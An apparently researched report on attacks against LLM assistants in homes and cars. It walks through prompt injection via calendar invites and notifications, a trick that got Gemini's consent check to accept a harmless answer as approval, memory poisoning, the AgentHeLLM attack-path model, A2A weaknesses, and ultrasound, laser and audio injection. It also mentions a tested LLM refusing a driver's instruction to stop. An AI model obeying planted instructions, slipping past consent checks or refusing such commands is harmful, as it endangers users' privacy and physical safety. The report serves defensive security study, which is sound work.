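The classifiers and reminders still depend on a model's judgement, whereas ordinary software can make the home agent wait for the user's approval regardless of what the invitation contains. Confirmation only works if the user understands the request and pays attention to it. If the assistant asks for approval every time it switches on a lamp, people will soon say yes without listening.

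Nassi and colleagues proposed stricter rules. The assistant could require confirmation whenever it is about to start another agent or app after reading outside material. It could also process each request with and without the outside material, and ask the user if the resulting actions differ. If a question about meetings led the assistant to try to open a window only when the outside material was included, that would be suspicious. But "take me to the place Jane suggested" would also give different results, so the driver would have to confirm a normal request. They estimated that a combination of such defences would make attacks much harder, but they did not build or test it.

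### Later attacks on Gemini and other assistants

A defence that stops known attacks may work less well against an attacker who studies it. SecurityWeek reported that in tests of Gemini 2.0, attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore built a system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. Google used the attacks from this system to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions and carry out the user's original request.

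Or Yair, who co-wrote the invitation study, then looked for a way past the new defences. He describes the result in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026). This time the planted text arrived in message notifications, which Gemini on Android can read aloud, so an attacker could use WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other app that shows notifications.

The old delayed trigger failed every time Yair tried it. By trial and error, he worked out that a security check probably compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output, so "yes" could open a window only if that output contained a question about the window. Yair then got Gemini to output two questions together. One requested permission to open the window, in a form the user would not hear or would not understand. The other was harmless, and when the user answered it, the check treated the answer as consent to open the window.

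This gave Yair control of home devices again. He also got Gemini to store a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task, neither of which had worked in the earlier research. Because the memory belongs to the user's Google account, a message received on a phone could affect Gemini on the user's other devices.

Yair reported the attack in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that an improved classifier blocked it. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. SafeBreach still considers the existing approach insufficient because one LLM processes both the system's instructions and the conversation with the user. An attacker therefore only has to make a planted instruction look legitimate enough.

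In January 2026 the security company Miggo described another attack through calendar invitations, this time with instructions in an event's description, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Gemini told the user that a time slot was free, which seemed a normal answer, but it also created a new event containing a summary of the user's private meetings. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that the attacker could read that event in many companies' calendars. Google confirmed and mitigated the flaw.

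*Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the invitation got past Google's detection model because its text looked harmless. A user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's meetings or create an event, so neither request looks like an attack by itself. A classifier would have to recognise that the two requests together, in an invitation from someone else, would reveal private information.

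Researchers have found similar weaknesses where the outside text is less obvious than an email. Tenable, a security company, showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a cloud computing system's activity logs. When an administrator asked Gemini Cloud Assist to summarise the log, the attacker could use the answer to phish for the administrator's password. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) described an attack that made Grok reveal a user's full chat history without the user clicking anything. The instructions arrived encrypted and Grok decrypted them, so a filter that inspected only the incoming text would probably have missed them.

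Google does not expect to finish defending against prompt injection, which Gavish (2026) describes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google now keeps its fixed rules, such as which actions need confirmation and which tools may follow one another, in a central system that it can change faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish also reports that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how many still succeed.

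### The same assistant in a car

Nassi and colleagues did not test a car, but they hoped their paper would change attitudes to LLM security as the Jeep attack had changed attitudes to car security. They wanted developers to deal with the problem before LLMs became more deeply integrated into autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

An attacker could reach a car's assistant in much the same way. Once the built-in Gemini has its planned access to Calendar and Google Home, an invitation read aloud in the car could open a window at the driver's home as the driver leaves for work. The attack would not need any of the vehicle's own functions, so it would not involve the gateway.

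Many other drivers use Gemini through Android Auto, which runs on the phone and uses the car's screen and speakers. Gemini can handle messages, email and calendar tasks there, and more than 250 million vehicles are compatible with Android Auto, according to Gadget Hacks' *Android Auto Gemini Update 2026*. The main concern in this setup is the phone's apps and accounts, since Android Auto generally does not operate the car's controls.

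Drivers are also easier to deceive than people who are looking at a screen. Yair points out that people are more likely to have notifications read aloud when they are not holding the phone, for example while driving. Someone who only listens cannot notice a second question on the display. When Gemini leaves out a suspicious message, Google displays a warning that it excluded some content for security reasons, but a driver watching the road may miss it.

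Drivers often ask for places to eat nearby, which gives attackers another possible way to plant text. Nassi and colleagues warn that someone could create a fake restaurant on Google Maps with instructions in its name. Those instructions could reach anyone who asked Gemini for a nearby restaurant, so the attacker would not need to know any email addresses. The researchers did not demonstrate this attack.

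The study's results do not show that planted text could operate a car's heating or seats. The in-car version of Gemini has different tools, and a carmaker can put its own enforcement layer between those tools and the vehicle. Google's defences may also protect drivers, but its two descriptions of them cover Workspace and the Gemini app and do not mention cars. The Zoom attack relied on an app on an Android phone, so it would fail in a car without a suitable app and camera.

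Nor do the results suggest a way to the brakes or steering, which would take a further weakness such as the Leaf's permissive gateway.

The timing of an attack on the functions Gemini can operate matters more in a car than in a flat. If the user triggers the attack by thanking the assistant, the attacker cannot choose the moment, and the car may be parked or travelling at motorway speed. Switching off a lamp at home is a nuisance, but if the assistant could switch off a car's headlamps, the same kind of command could leave the driver unable to see an unlit road.

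## The Lynk & Co crash after a voice command switched off the headlights

On 25 February 2026, the voice system of a car driving on an unlit highway in China misinterpreted a request to turn off the reading lights and turned off the headlights instead, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). Nobody had attacked the car. It was a Z20, a compact electric SUV from Lynk & Co, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely.

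The driver tried and failed to turn the headlights back on by voice, and the car hit the guardrail. A dashcam filmed the crash. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car-news service, reported no injuries. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, was more cautious about the occupants' condition but noted that they seemed to be talking normally just after the crash.

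### What the company confirmed

Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, confirmed on the social network Weibo the next evening that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*. He apologised and announced a software update. Neither Gasgoo nor Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) quotes him on why the assistant misread the request or why the lights did not come back on.

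The other details come from the driver, the video and the press, and the accounts differ. Most say the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) says a passenger did. Global Times gives the request as "turn off the reading light", while a report by Internet Info Agency on 1 March gives it as "turn off all reading lights", which is easier to confuse with a request to turn off all the lights.

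Accounts also differ on what happened when the driver tried to turn the lights back on. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the assistant replied that the operation "could not be completed". Internet Info Agency reported that the assistant failed to respond to several attempts to wake it. Both may be true if the driver tried more than once. Without knowing the car's speed and the time between losing the lights and hitting the barrier, it is hard to tell whether a faster way to restore the lights would have prevented the crash.

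### Did the assistant use an LLM?

The published evidence does not show whether an LLM interpreted the request. The Z20's infotainment system is called LYNK Flyme Auto. According to ChinaEVHome's *Geely Unveils Flyme Auto 2* (2025), Geely launched a new generation of this software in August 2025, with an assistant named Eva that uses the company's large AI model. Two other car models, one of them a Lynk & Co, got the new software first. Geely promised to send it to existing owners as well, but the article does not mention the Z20.

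The Z20 received version 2.5.0 of LYNK Flyme Auto in August 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Lynk & Co Z20 Receives LYNK Flyme Auto 2.5.0 Update* (2026). That was six months after the crash, so the update doesn't show which version the car was running in February.

The mistake alone is little evidence of whether an LLM was responsible. An LLM could have chosen a tool for all the lights instead of the one for the reading lights. A system built on fixed commands could have made the same mistake if it had no entry for the reading lights and picked the closest match. A car can also use both, with the older fixed-command system handling simple commands and an LLM handling conversation.

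The crash is therefore weak evidence about how often LLMs make mistakes, but much better evidence about what a car may do after one, because either kind of software would have ended up requesting that the headlights be turned off.

### Where the failure lay

The initial error could have occurred in speech recognition or in interpretation. The recogniser may have dropped the word "reading", in which case the next stage may have correctly interpreted the wrong text. Otherwise, the next stage misinterpreted the right text. Lynk & Co may be able to tell which happened from the car's records, but outsiders cannot.

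Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the incident was essentially a problem of voice recognition and control logic. He called it a stage in the development of intelligent cars rather than a failure of product quality, and expected voice recognition to take five to ten years or more to mature. That forecast is plausible, but it is a weak excuse for the control logic, because carmakers already knew how to stop a misheard command from turning off the headlights.

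The more serious failure was that the car's software let the command switch off the headlights while the car was travelling fast in the dark. Gasgoo calls the missing check a "safety gate". Before carrying out a command, the software would check the car's speed and whether it is night, then reject a dangerous command or ask for confirmation. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a study of such permission decisions, also lists refusal, confirmation and a return to manual control among the responses an assistant may need.

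Such a check was feasible. Gasgoo reported that owners of other Lynk & Co models found that their cars rejected a spoken request to turn off the lights in Drive. Internet Info Agency attributes the Z20's behaviour partly to its centralised electronics, in which Lynk & Co had not adequately isolated the permissions for safety-critical operations. A gateway between networks would probably not have helped, because Lynk & Co had deliberately let the voice system operate the lights.

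In the published accounts, the last failure came when the driver asked the voice system to turn the headlights back on. The system had just misread one command and could not carry out this one. Turning headlights on at night is hardly ever dangerous, so a car could safely accept any spoken request to turn them on, even if it refuses every spoken request to turn them off.

Owners told Gasgoo that pulling and holding the high-beam lever forced the lights on, although they had to restart the system to get back to normal. A driver who did not know this was unlikely to discover it in the few seconds available. Lei Wen, a lawyer whom Gasgoo interviewed, said the manufacturer should bear full liability if it had hidden the physical controls or designed them unreasonably, and had not given adequate instructions. A complete manual and proper warnings might reduce its liability.

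Voice control can also be too slow for an emergency. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second, and the driver has to say the request before the system can act on it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns speech into driving commands. Some models responded in under a tenth of a second, but some of the more capable ones took many seconds. One model also refused an instruction to stop.

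The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, did not test the Z20's assistant, and they aimed to show that such failures exist rather than measure how common they are. But a driver who can restore the headlights only by voice needs every stage to work quickly while the car is moving without them. A physical switch avoids this dependence because it doesn't have to interpret a command.

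### The same command from an attacker

The crash matters for security because the Z20 would turn off its headlights at speed when its voice system sent the command, whatever the reason. An attacker who can send that command can also turn off the headlights. An LLM assistant that could operate the headlights might send it after reading instructions planted in a message.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a Z20. If the car's assistant did not read messages or other outside text, an attacker could not have used a planted message and would have had to get the command to the car's microphone or break into its software. The crash shows only the second half of an attack, in which a command switches off the headlights.

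A low error rate is also less reassuring when the car may be attacked, because an attacker can request the harmful action directly or use a phrase known to trigger it. If an assistant confuses the reading lights with the headlights once in a million requests, an engineer might decide that the danger to any one driver is small, but that judgment covers only accidental errors.

Such a phrase was easy to find after the crash. By 26 February drivers were posting videos of themselves testing whether their own cars would switch off the headlights while moving. Some Lynk & Co owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash. They seem to have treated it as a quirk they could work around, though a security researcher would probably have reported it as a vulnerability.

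### What owners found in other makes

The tests showed that other brands' cars had the problem too. The table combines the results that Internet Info Agency reported on 27 February with Gasgoo's reporting on other Lynk & Co models.

| Make or model | Response to a spoken request to turn off the lights while driving |
|---|---|
| Zeekr | Turned off the headlights when the driver said "turn off all lights" |
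| Deepal S05 | Turned off the exterior lights at the same command |
| Other Lynk & Co models | Rejected the request in Drive |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Required the car to be in Park |
| XPeng | Allowed it only through shortcuts that the owner had set up |

These tests were informal, and the results may depend on the model and software version. They show that some cars behaved this way, but not how common the behaviour was. InsideEVs noted that the Z20 is sold in Europe as the Lynk & Co 02, and that it was unclear whether any cars outside China had the same flaw.

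In the tests, most cars blocked specific commands to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted vague commands about all the lights, Ismail writes, citing the news site CnEVPost. One likely explanation is that the carmaker had applied the safety check only to the command "turn off the headlights" and not to every command that affects the headlights, so a command for all the lights would turn them off without a check.

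Zeekr's customer support said that drivers could normally switch off the headlights by voice only in Park, which contradicted the tests. Deepal's said only that "actual operation takes precedence", without explaining what the car would do on a dark road.

Zeekr, which also belongs to Geely, said in February 2025 that it had built DeepSeek's R1 large language model into its Eva assistant, according to TechNode's *China's Geely, Dongfeng to be first automakers to embrace DeepSeek* (2025). This announcement does not establish that R1 handled the lighting commands in the owners' tests.

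### Why the fixed rule works

Lynk & Co had its update ready within about a day of the crash. The update applies to every Z20 and installs automatically when the car is connected to the internet. While the car is moving, the driver can now turn off the headlights only by hand.

This rule is a simple enforcement layer that doesn't depend on the assistant understanding the driver correctly. The assistant may mishear "reading light", choose the wrong tool or follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a message. In each case, the voice system sends a request to turn off the headlights, and the software rejects it because the car is moving. An engineer can test this rule with a handful of cases.

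The rule also barely inconveniences drivers. Few people want to turn off their headlights while driving at night, and those who do can still do so by hand.

Zeekr instead responded first by refining how its software interprets vague commands, according to a report by Internet Info Agency on 8 March, and by beginning a review of safety-related functions across all its models. Better interpretation will prevent some accidents, but an attacker can look for a phrase that the engineers did not consider. The review could do more for security if it leads to rules about the actions themselves.

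A fixed rule protects the driver only if it checks every request from the assistant. If it covers the headlight command but not a command for all the lights, or a shortcut that an owner has set up, the assistant could still turn off the headlights while the car is moving. The software also needs a reliable signal that the car is moving. A rule that depends only on movement would still let a voice command turn off the lights of a car that has stopped in the road at night, where other drivers need to see it.

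The new rule Mu Jun announced covers only switching the headlights off. It makes drivers much less likely to have to turn them back on, but gives them no better way to do so if the lights go off for another reason. Caixin reports that after the crash, industry experts called for carmakers to keep physical controls for safety-related functions. On 12 February, China's industry ministry had already proposed requiring such controls for several functions.

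Lynk & Co sent out a remote update but did not formally recall the cars. Some experts thought it should have recalled them, for transparency. The update reached drivers much faster than garage visits would have. But an update that installs only when a car is online can miss some cars, and the public cannot learn from a company's announcement how many cars have it.

The announcement also does not specify what counts as turning the lights off by hand. A switch wired separately from the infotainment system would be hard for an intruder in that system to imitate. If a press on the touchscreen also counts, an intruder who controls the infotainment system might be able to send the same message as a press. The rule would then stop a manipulated assistant but not someone who had broken into the computer it runs on.

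## Attack paths through an in-car agent: a threat model from BMW and Munich

A carmaker can forbid a dangerous command only if someone has thought of it. After a crash, Lynk & Co banned switching off the headlights by voice. Stappen and colleagues propose AgentHeLLM (Agent Hazard Exploration for LLM Assistants), a method for finding such weaknesses earlier by systematically searching for the routes an attacker could take through an in-car assistant.

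AgentHeLLM is a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in a system and how. One half lists the human values an attack could harm, such as bodily health, privacy and money. The other half describes attack paths, the routes an attacker could take to cause that harm. Its creators have published a program that searches for these paths.

The threat model separates harms from attack paths because the car industry already does so. In the industry's standard method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), engineers identify what needs protection and work out how someone might attack it as separate tasks. But TARA dates from a time when car software had well-defined inputs and behaved predictably, whereas an LLM that reads email takes inputs that aren't well defined and doesn't behave predictably.

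### A map of who can pass text to whom

The engineer first draws the assistant and its surroundings as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Some points are actors, which can process what they receive and respond to it, such as the assistant, the driver and a restaurant's booking agent. The others are datasources, which only store information, such as the inbox, the calendar and the assistant's long-term memory. The arrows represent four kinds of link between these points.

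| Link | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | An actor retrieves data from a datasource | The assistant fetches today's appointments |
| Write | An actor stores data in a datasource | A stranger sends an email to the driver's inbox |
| Communicate | An actor starts a conversation with another actor | The assistant asks a booking agent for a table |
| Respond | An actor replies in a conversation that the other actor started | The booking agent offers a table at eight |

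A malicious booking agent that can only reply must wait for the assistant to contact it, or find a way to make the assistant do so.

An attack can also pass through the driver. In one of the paper's examples, a manipulated WhatsApp message leads the driver to give the assistant a harmful command. Because the command comes from the driver, even an LLM that perfectly separates instructions from data might carry it out, though an enforcement layer could still block it.

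### Poison paths and trigger paths

A poison path is the route that malicious text takes from the attacker to its target. A trigger path is the series of actions that causes the target to process the text. In the calendar attack on Gemini, the invitation's route into the calendar was the poison path, and the victim's question about meetings was the trigger.

Stappen and colleagues find the same pattern in two flaws in office and programming software. In EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacker sent the victim an email. Any harmless question that led Copilot to retrieve the email could set off the attack. In CurXecute, the attacker posted the attack text in a public Slack channel. It took effect when a programmer asked the AI in the Cursor code editor to look at that channel.

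Often the attacker can wait for the victim to ask the question that triggers the attack. Otherwise the attacker has to cause the trigger, for example by getting the driver to ask that question. This takes a chain of actions over the same four kinds of link, so the authors treat a trigger path as an attack within the attack. Its goal is to make an actor do a particular thing, such as open a file, and it may need its own trigger.

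A carmaker can intervene on either path, by keeping strangers' text out of a datasource or by restricting when the assistant reads that datasource and what it may do afterwards.

### Counting the cost of a poisoned memory

The program ranks attacks by cost, which is roughly the number of actions they take. It calculates the cost of each step as follows:

**step cost = push + activation trigger + consumption trigger**

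Every step has a push, the action that moves the malicious text forward, such as writing it to a datasource or sending it to an actor. To reply in a conversation that nobody has started yet, the attacker also needs an activation trigger, which takes no effort if the conversation is already open. A consumption trigger makes an actor read text stored in a datasource. Each action in a chain of triggers counts as 1 unit of effort.

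Suppose an attacker has taken over a restaurant's booking agent and wants to plant a false preference in the assistant's long-term memory. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also count each push as 1.

The driver asks for a table, and the assistant contacts the booking agent. This opens the conversation, so the activation cost is 0. The booking agent's reply contains the planted text and goes straight to the assistant, so the consumption cost is also 0.

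The text then leads the assistant to save the false preference, which has no effect until the assistant reads it back on a later drive. Suppose the attacker sends the driver a message about eating out, and the driver asks the assistant for a recommendation. The assistant then consults its memory and reads the false preference.

| Step | Push | Activation | Consumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
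| The booking agent's reply reaches the assistant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant saves the text and reads it on a later drive | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Whole attack | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the assistant instead loads all saved preferences whenever the car starts, the attacker no longer has to influence the driver. Stappen and colleagues call automatic monitoring of a datasource a "watch", and the program assigns it a cost of 1. The second step then costs 2 and the whole attack 3. If the driver had not asked for a table, the attacker would first have to get the assistant to contact the booking agent. Doing so through another chain of two actions would raise the cost of the first step from 1 to 3.

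Automatic monitoring often makes an assistant useful. Drivers like to hear about new messages without asking, and few would want to tell the assistant every morning to remember their preferences. The calculation shows that this convenience also saves the attacker work.

Planting text in this way is called memory poisoning, and the stored text can include conditions for when the attack happens. In another of the paper's examples, a false rule in memory makes the assistant send out the car's location when the temperature rises above a certain level, without further action by the attacker.

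The carmaker can stop the attack by blocking one of its steps. If the assistant cannot write to its memory while another agent's text is in its context, the attack in the table ends after the first step. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an open community of security specialists, recommends checking what an assistant stores, keeping sessions apart, and saving snapshots of the memory so that engineers can restore an earlier version.

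The costs help compare routes through one system, but they are a poor measure of how hard an attack is, because the program treats every link as equally easy to exploit, whether or not a filter protects it. Google's improved defences stopped the original calendar attack without removing any of Gemini's links, so a graph of those links would have been the same before and after.

### A search within a search

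To calculate the cost of a step, the program must find the lowest-cost way to trigger it, so it runs one search inside another.

The outer search uses A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to look for poison paths. A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total score, which is the score so far plus an estimate for the remaining steps. When the outer search reaches a step that needs a trigger, an inner search looks for the shortest chain of actions that would provide it.

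The inner search is breadth-first: it tries every chain of one action, then every chain of two, and so on. Each action has a cost of 1, so the first chain that works also has the lowest cost. In the example, the inner search would find the chain through the driver and return a cost of 2. The outer search adds this cost to the step and continues.

Stappen and colleagues argue that a single search would treat each trigger action as a full step of the attack, making attacks with planted text look much harder than they are. They report no measurements to support this, and their own formula also adds the difficulty of triggers to the total. A more obvious advantage of their approach is that the results keep the text's route separate from the actions that trigger it, so an engineer can see which to block.

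The program also has to allow loops, because the memory attack passes through the assistant once to store the text and again to read it. The quickest route on a road map never contains a loop. A limit on the total cost stops the search from looping forever.

### Why agents that talk to each other matter

The booking agent in the example could connect to the car through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets AI agents from different companies exchange requests and results. Google launched it in April 2025. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Huawei already uses A2A to connect its assistant Celia with agents inside apps. SoundHound offers carmakers a platform for bookings and other in-car services that supports A2A (*SoundHound Unveils Agentic AI Platform for In-Vehicle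 Commerce at CES*).

Stappen and colleagues object that A2A authenticates the sender of a message but not its content. Encryption and credentials can prove that a message came from the restaurant's agent, but not that the agent is honest or free from manipulation, so messages from an agent that an attacker has taken over still pass every check.

The messages can contain free text, files or sets of named values, and the protocol puts few limits on their content. The authors suspect that this structured format may even increase the risk. A developer who carefully checks free text might trust a field for the restaurant's name, but an attacker can put instructions there just as easily.

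They also write that A2A does not distinguish between instructions from a person and those from another agent. Both enter the receiving model's context with the same privileges, so the model may treat another agent's text like the driver's.

The first stable version of the protocol, 1.0, appeared in March 2026, a month after the paper. It was still in use in November, when the software company MuleSoft updated a connector for it, according to MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires production systems to encrypt their connections and agents to authenticate every request they receive.

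The new version also specifies how companies can sign their agent cards, so that other agents can detect a forged or altered card. The signature doesn't protect the messages that follow. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, adds that a valid signature doesn't show that the organisation behind it deserves trust. The card can also carry an attack, because its descriptions go into the other agent's context, and Ghumare advises developers to treat it as untrusted input. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), A2A's guide to extensions, which let developers add their own data to messages, gives the same advice about data from outside parties.

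An agent can now pause mid-task to request a credential or a person's approval. This does not itself authorise anything. The pause helps if the agent recognises that an action is risky, but a manipulated agent may not stop to ask.

The paper's point about privileges needs some qualification for version 1.0, which labels each message as coming from the user's side or the agent's side. The user's side includes any client, according to the documentation of one implementation, *ra2a 0.10.0*, and a client can be another company's program. Any requests a car's assistant accepts from outside agents therefore have the same label as a person's requests.

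When the assistant contacts a restaurant's agent, however, the reply has the agent label. The carmaker's software can use the label to keep the reply separate from the driver's words, for example by preventing the reply from triggering any tool call that affects the car. If the software only passes the label to the LLM, the protection again depends on its judgement.

### Testing the criticism of OWASP

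Engineers can also start from a published list of threats, such as one of OWASP's well-known lists. Stappen and colleagues criticise OWASP's list for AI agents because it mixes methods with consequences. For example, "memory poisoning" is a method that an attacker could use to expose the driver's location, frighten the driver or bias the assistant's recommendations. The list also includes "sensitive information disclosure", a consequence that many methods could produce. An engineer using such a list cannot tell whether it covers every method or every consequence.

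The authors count ten categories, of which seven are methods, two are consequences and one is both. That count doesn't match the OWASP document they cite. Torkura (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Part I*, showed 15 threats from it in April 2025, and version 1.1, from December 2025, has 17. Version 1.1 also has no entry called "sensitive information disclosure". That entry appears in a separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, so the authors may have confused or combined the two lists.

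Their criticism does fit the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The 2026 edition ranks prompt injection, a method, first and sensitive information disclosure, an outcome, second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's newer Top 10 for AI agents has the same problem to a lesser degree. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists memory poisoning and tool misuse alongside "cascading failures", in which false signals spread through automated systems and do increasing damage.

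The current version, 1.1, describes tool misuse through a poisoned document database and through poisoned memory. This makes it harder to sustain the authors' further complaint that an engineer who looks up "tool misuse" gets no guidance on attacks through the documents an assistant searches. Version 1.1 also guides readers to the relevant threats with six questions, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory or works with other agents.

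These scenarios are only examples, so an engineer cannot use them to check that every path in a particular car has been considered. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* extends OWASP's original 15 threats to 47 and sorts them by the layer of the system they affect, but even this longer list could miss a dangerous combination of links in one carmaker's design. OWASP deliberately followed no specific methodology, partly because methodologies can deter newcomers, and it recommends that organisations choose one that suits them.

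OWASP (2026) used thousands of real incidents to update its list of risks for LLM applications, which gives it evidence about which risks matter in practice that a graph search cannot provide. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that experts' judgement and the incident data matched most clearly on "excessive agency", now third on the list. The term covers AI systems with more tools or freedom to act than they need, so the finding supports the case for giving an in-car assistant few powers.

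*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) also applies OWASP's work to cars, despite the mixed categories. It rates the threats on four criteria and adds up the scores. In one of its tables, memory poisoning, tool misuse and the poisoning of communication between agents each receive 12 points, while overwhelming a human supervisor receives 7. These scores are the researchers' judgements, but they are meant to separate serious threats from lesser ones. AgentHeLLM's path costs don't make that distinction, because a short path may lead only to a minor harm, such as an annoying song.

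### What the map leaves out

Stappen and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows whether a path exists, not how likely an attack is to succeed. They suggest adding estimates of each injection's difficulty and comparing the results with and without a proposed defence. An engineer can already do a simple version of that comparison by deleting a link and running the search again. This works for a defence that removes a connection, but not for a filter that blocks only most attacks.

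The model also holds only if the system doesn't change. An update that adds data sources, as Tesla's did for Grok, leaves the graph out of date. A2A makes the problem worse, because an assistant may find new agents in an online directory while the car is in use. A carmaker can avoid this by limiting the assistant to a fixed list of approved agents, but the driver then gets fewer services.

The paper is unclear about whether the program accounts for automatic reading. Its cost model uses regular checks for new email as the example of a watch, but the paper lists the same example under limitations, as a case the program excludes because the victim reads planted text unprompted. Most likely, the program accounts for automatic reading only where an engineer has marked it in the graph. If the engineer forgets to mark that the assistant checks the inbox by itself, the program will overestimate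 the cost of an attack by email or miss the attack.

The researchers have not validated the method on production cars. The BMW employees among them are well placed to know how such assistants work, but the paper reports no results from a BMW, so it cannot show whether the program finds attacks that experienced engineers would miss. It does show that the approach can be turned into working software, and the code is public, so other researchers can test it.

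An engineer also has to decide what to include in the graph. The paper's examples of datasources are mostly places where people store text, such as messages and calendars. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* warns that an attack on a car's sensors can also mislead its AI agents, because they rely on summaries of what the sensors detect. These summaries can look consistent and still be wrong, so a complete graph would need to include the car's cameras and microphones.

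## Hidden sounds and printed signs as commands to machines

In the calendar attacks on Gemini, the planted instructions were text in an online account. An attacker can also put instructions in a machine's surroundings, as sounds that people do not notice or as words on a sign in front of a camera. Sound attacks are older, because voice assistants took commands for years before they ran on LLMs.

### Ultrasound and laser light

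In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) controlled phones, smart speakers and a car's navigation system by shifting recorded voice commands into ultrasound, which people cannot hear. The microphone distorts the ultrasound in a way that recreates the command at its normal pitch. This happens before the device's electronics filter out ultrasound, so the recreated command passes through the filter and reaches speech recognition.

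An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound that reaches it. A real microphone adds a small amount proportional to the square of the sound:

**output = A × s + B × s²**

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are constants that depend on the microphone. The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone whose loudness follows the recorded command m, so s = (1 + m) × tone. Squaring this gives (1 + m)² × tone². The square of a pure tone is a constant plus a tone at twice the pitch, so part of the result is (1 + m)² times a constant, which contains no ultrasound. Since (1 + m)² = 1 + 2m + m², that part contains the original command. The filter removes the remaining ultrasound and passes the command to the speech recogniser.

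The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 types of device that Zhang and colleagues tried, but its range varied from 2 centimetres to 1.75 metres. The navigation system in the car they tested, an Audi Q3, accepted an inaudible command. But someone first had to switch on voice control by hand, and the attack worked only within 10 centimetres of the microphone, where an attacker could use the touchscreen instead.

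Background noise also weakened the attack. A command to put an Apple Watch into airplane mode worked every time with office noise but only 30% of the time with street noise.

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) used a laser to attack from much farther away. The small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to changes in light as if they were changes in air pressure. The researchers varied the beam's brightness to match a recorded command, and the microphone turned the light back into an audio signal. They controlled some smart speakers from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. In another test, they aimed from a bell tower at a speaker 75 metres away, behind a closed double-glazed window.

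They also reached two makes of car through smart speakers rather than the cars' own microphones. Some owners link their car to a voice assistant at home so they can warm up the car before leaving, and an attacker who controls the smart speaker can use that link.

With a Tesla Model S, the researchers could find the car's location, unlock the doors and boot, and control charging and climate, all without a PIN. The paper's abstract lists Tesla among the cars an attacker could unlock and start, but in the detailed results, the Model S would not start unless the key was nearby. Ford required a PIN to unlock the doors or start the engine remotely, but did not limit wrong guesses. On a smart door lock with the same weakness, trying every four-digit code took 36 hours. The researchers opened the Ford's doors and started its engine, but the engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of Park.

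In both cars, a fixed rule stopped the attacker from driving away, even though the assistant had accepted the attacker's commands. Like Lynk & Co's later rule for headlights, these rules applied regardless of who gave the command or how.

The ultrasound and laser attacks exploit the microphone, so better speech recognition does little to stop them, but better hardware can help. The iPhone 6 Plus largely resisted the ultrasound, and a cover that lets sound travel around it can keep a laser beam off the microphone.

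A device with several microphones can also compare their signals to detect an attack. A narrow laser beam reaches only one microphone, although an attacker can use a wider beam to hit several. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, and a detector called EarArray looks for this difference, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) instead proposes looking for traces that the laser leaves in the recording.

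### Hidden instructions for audio-language models

Ultrasound and laser attacks deliver ordinary spoken commands without audible sound. A newer kind of attack hides instructions in sound that people can hear, such as music or conversation. It targets audio-language models, which process sound directly instead of first turning it into text. A recording may be the user's request or material the user wants analysed, and these models cannot reliably tell the two apart.

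*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called AudioHijack on 13 openly available models. The attacker controls only a recording, which the victim gives to the model with a request, such as to transcribe it.

The researchers' software repeatedly makes small changes to the recording until the model's answer begins with words the attacker chose. The model then often continues as if the user had requested the action those words describe. The changes sound like a room's natural echo, so a listener is unlikely to find them suspicious.

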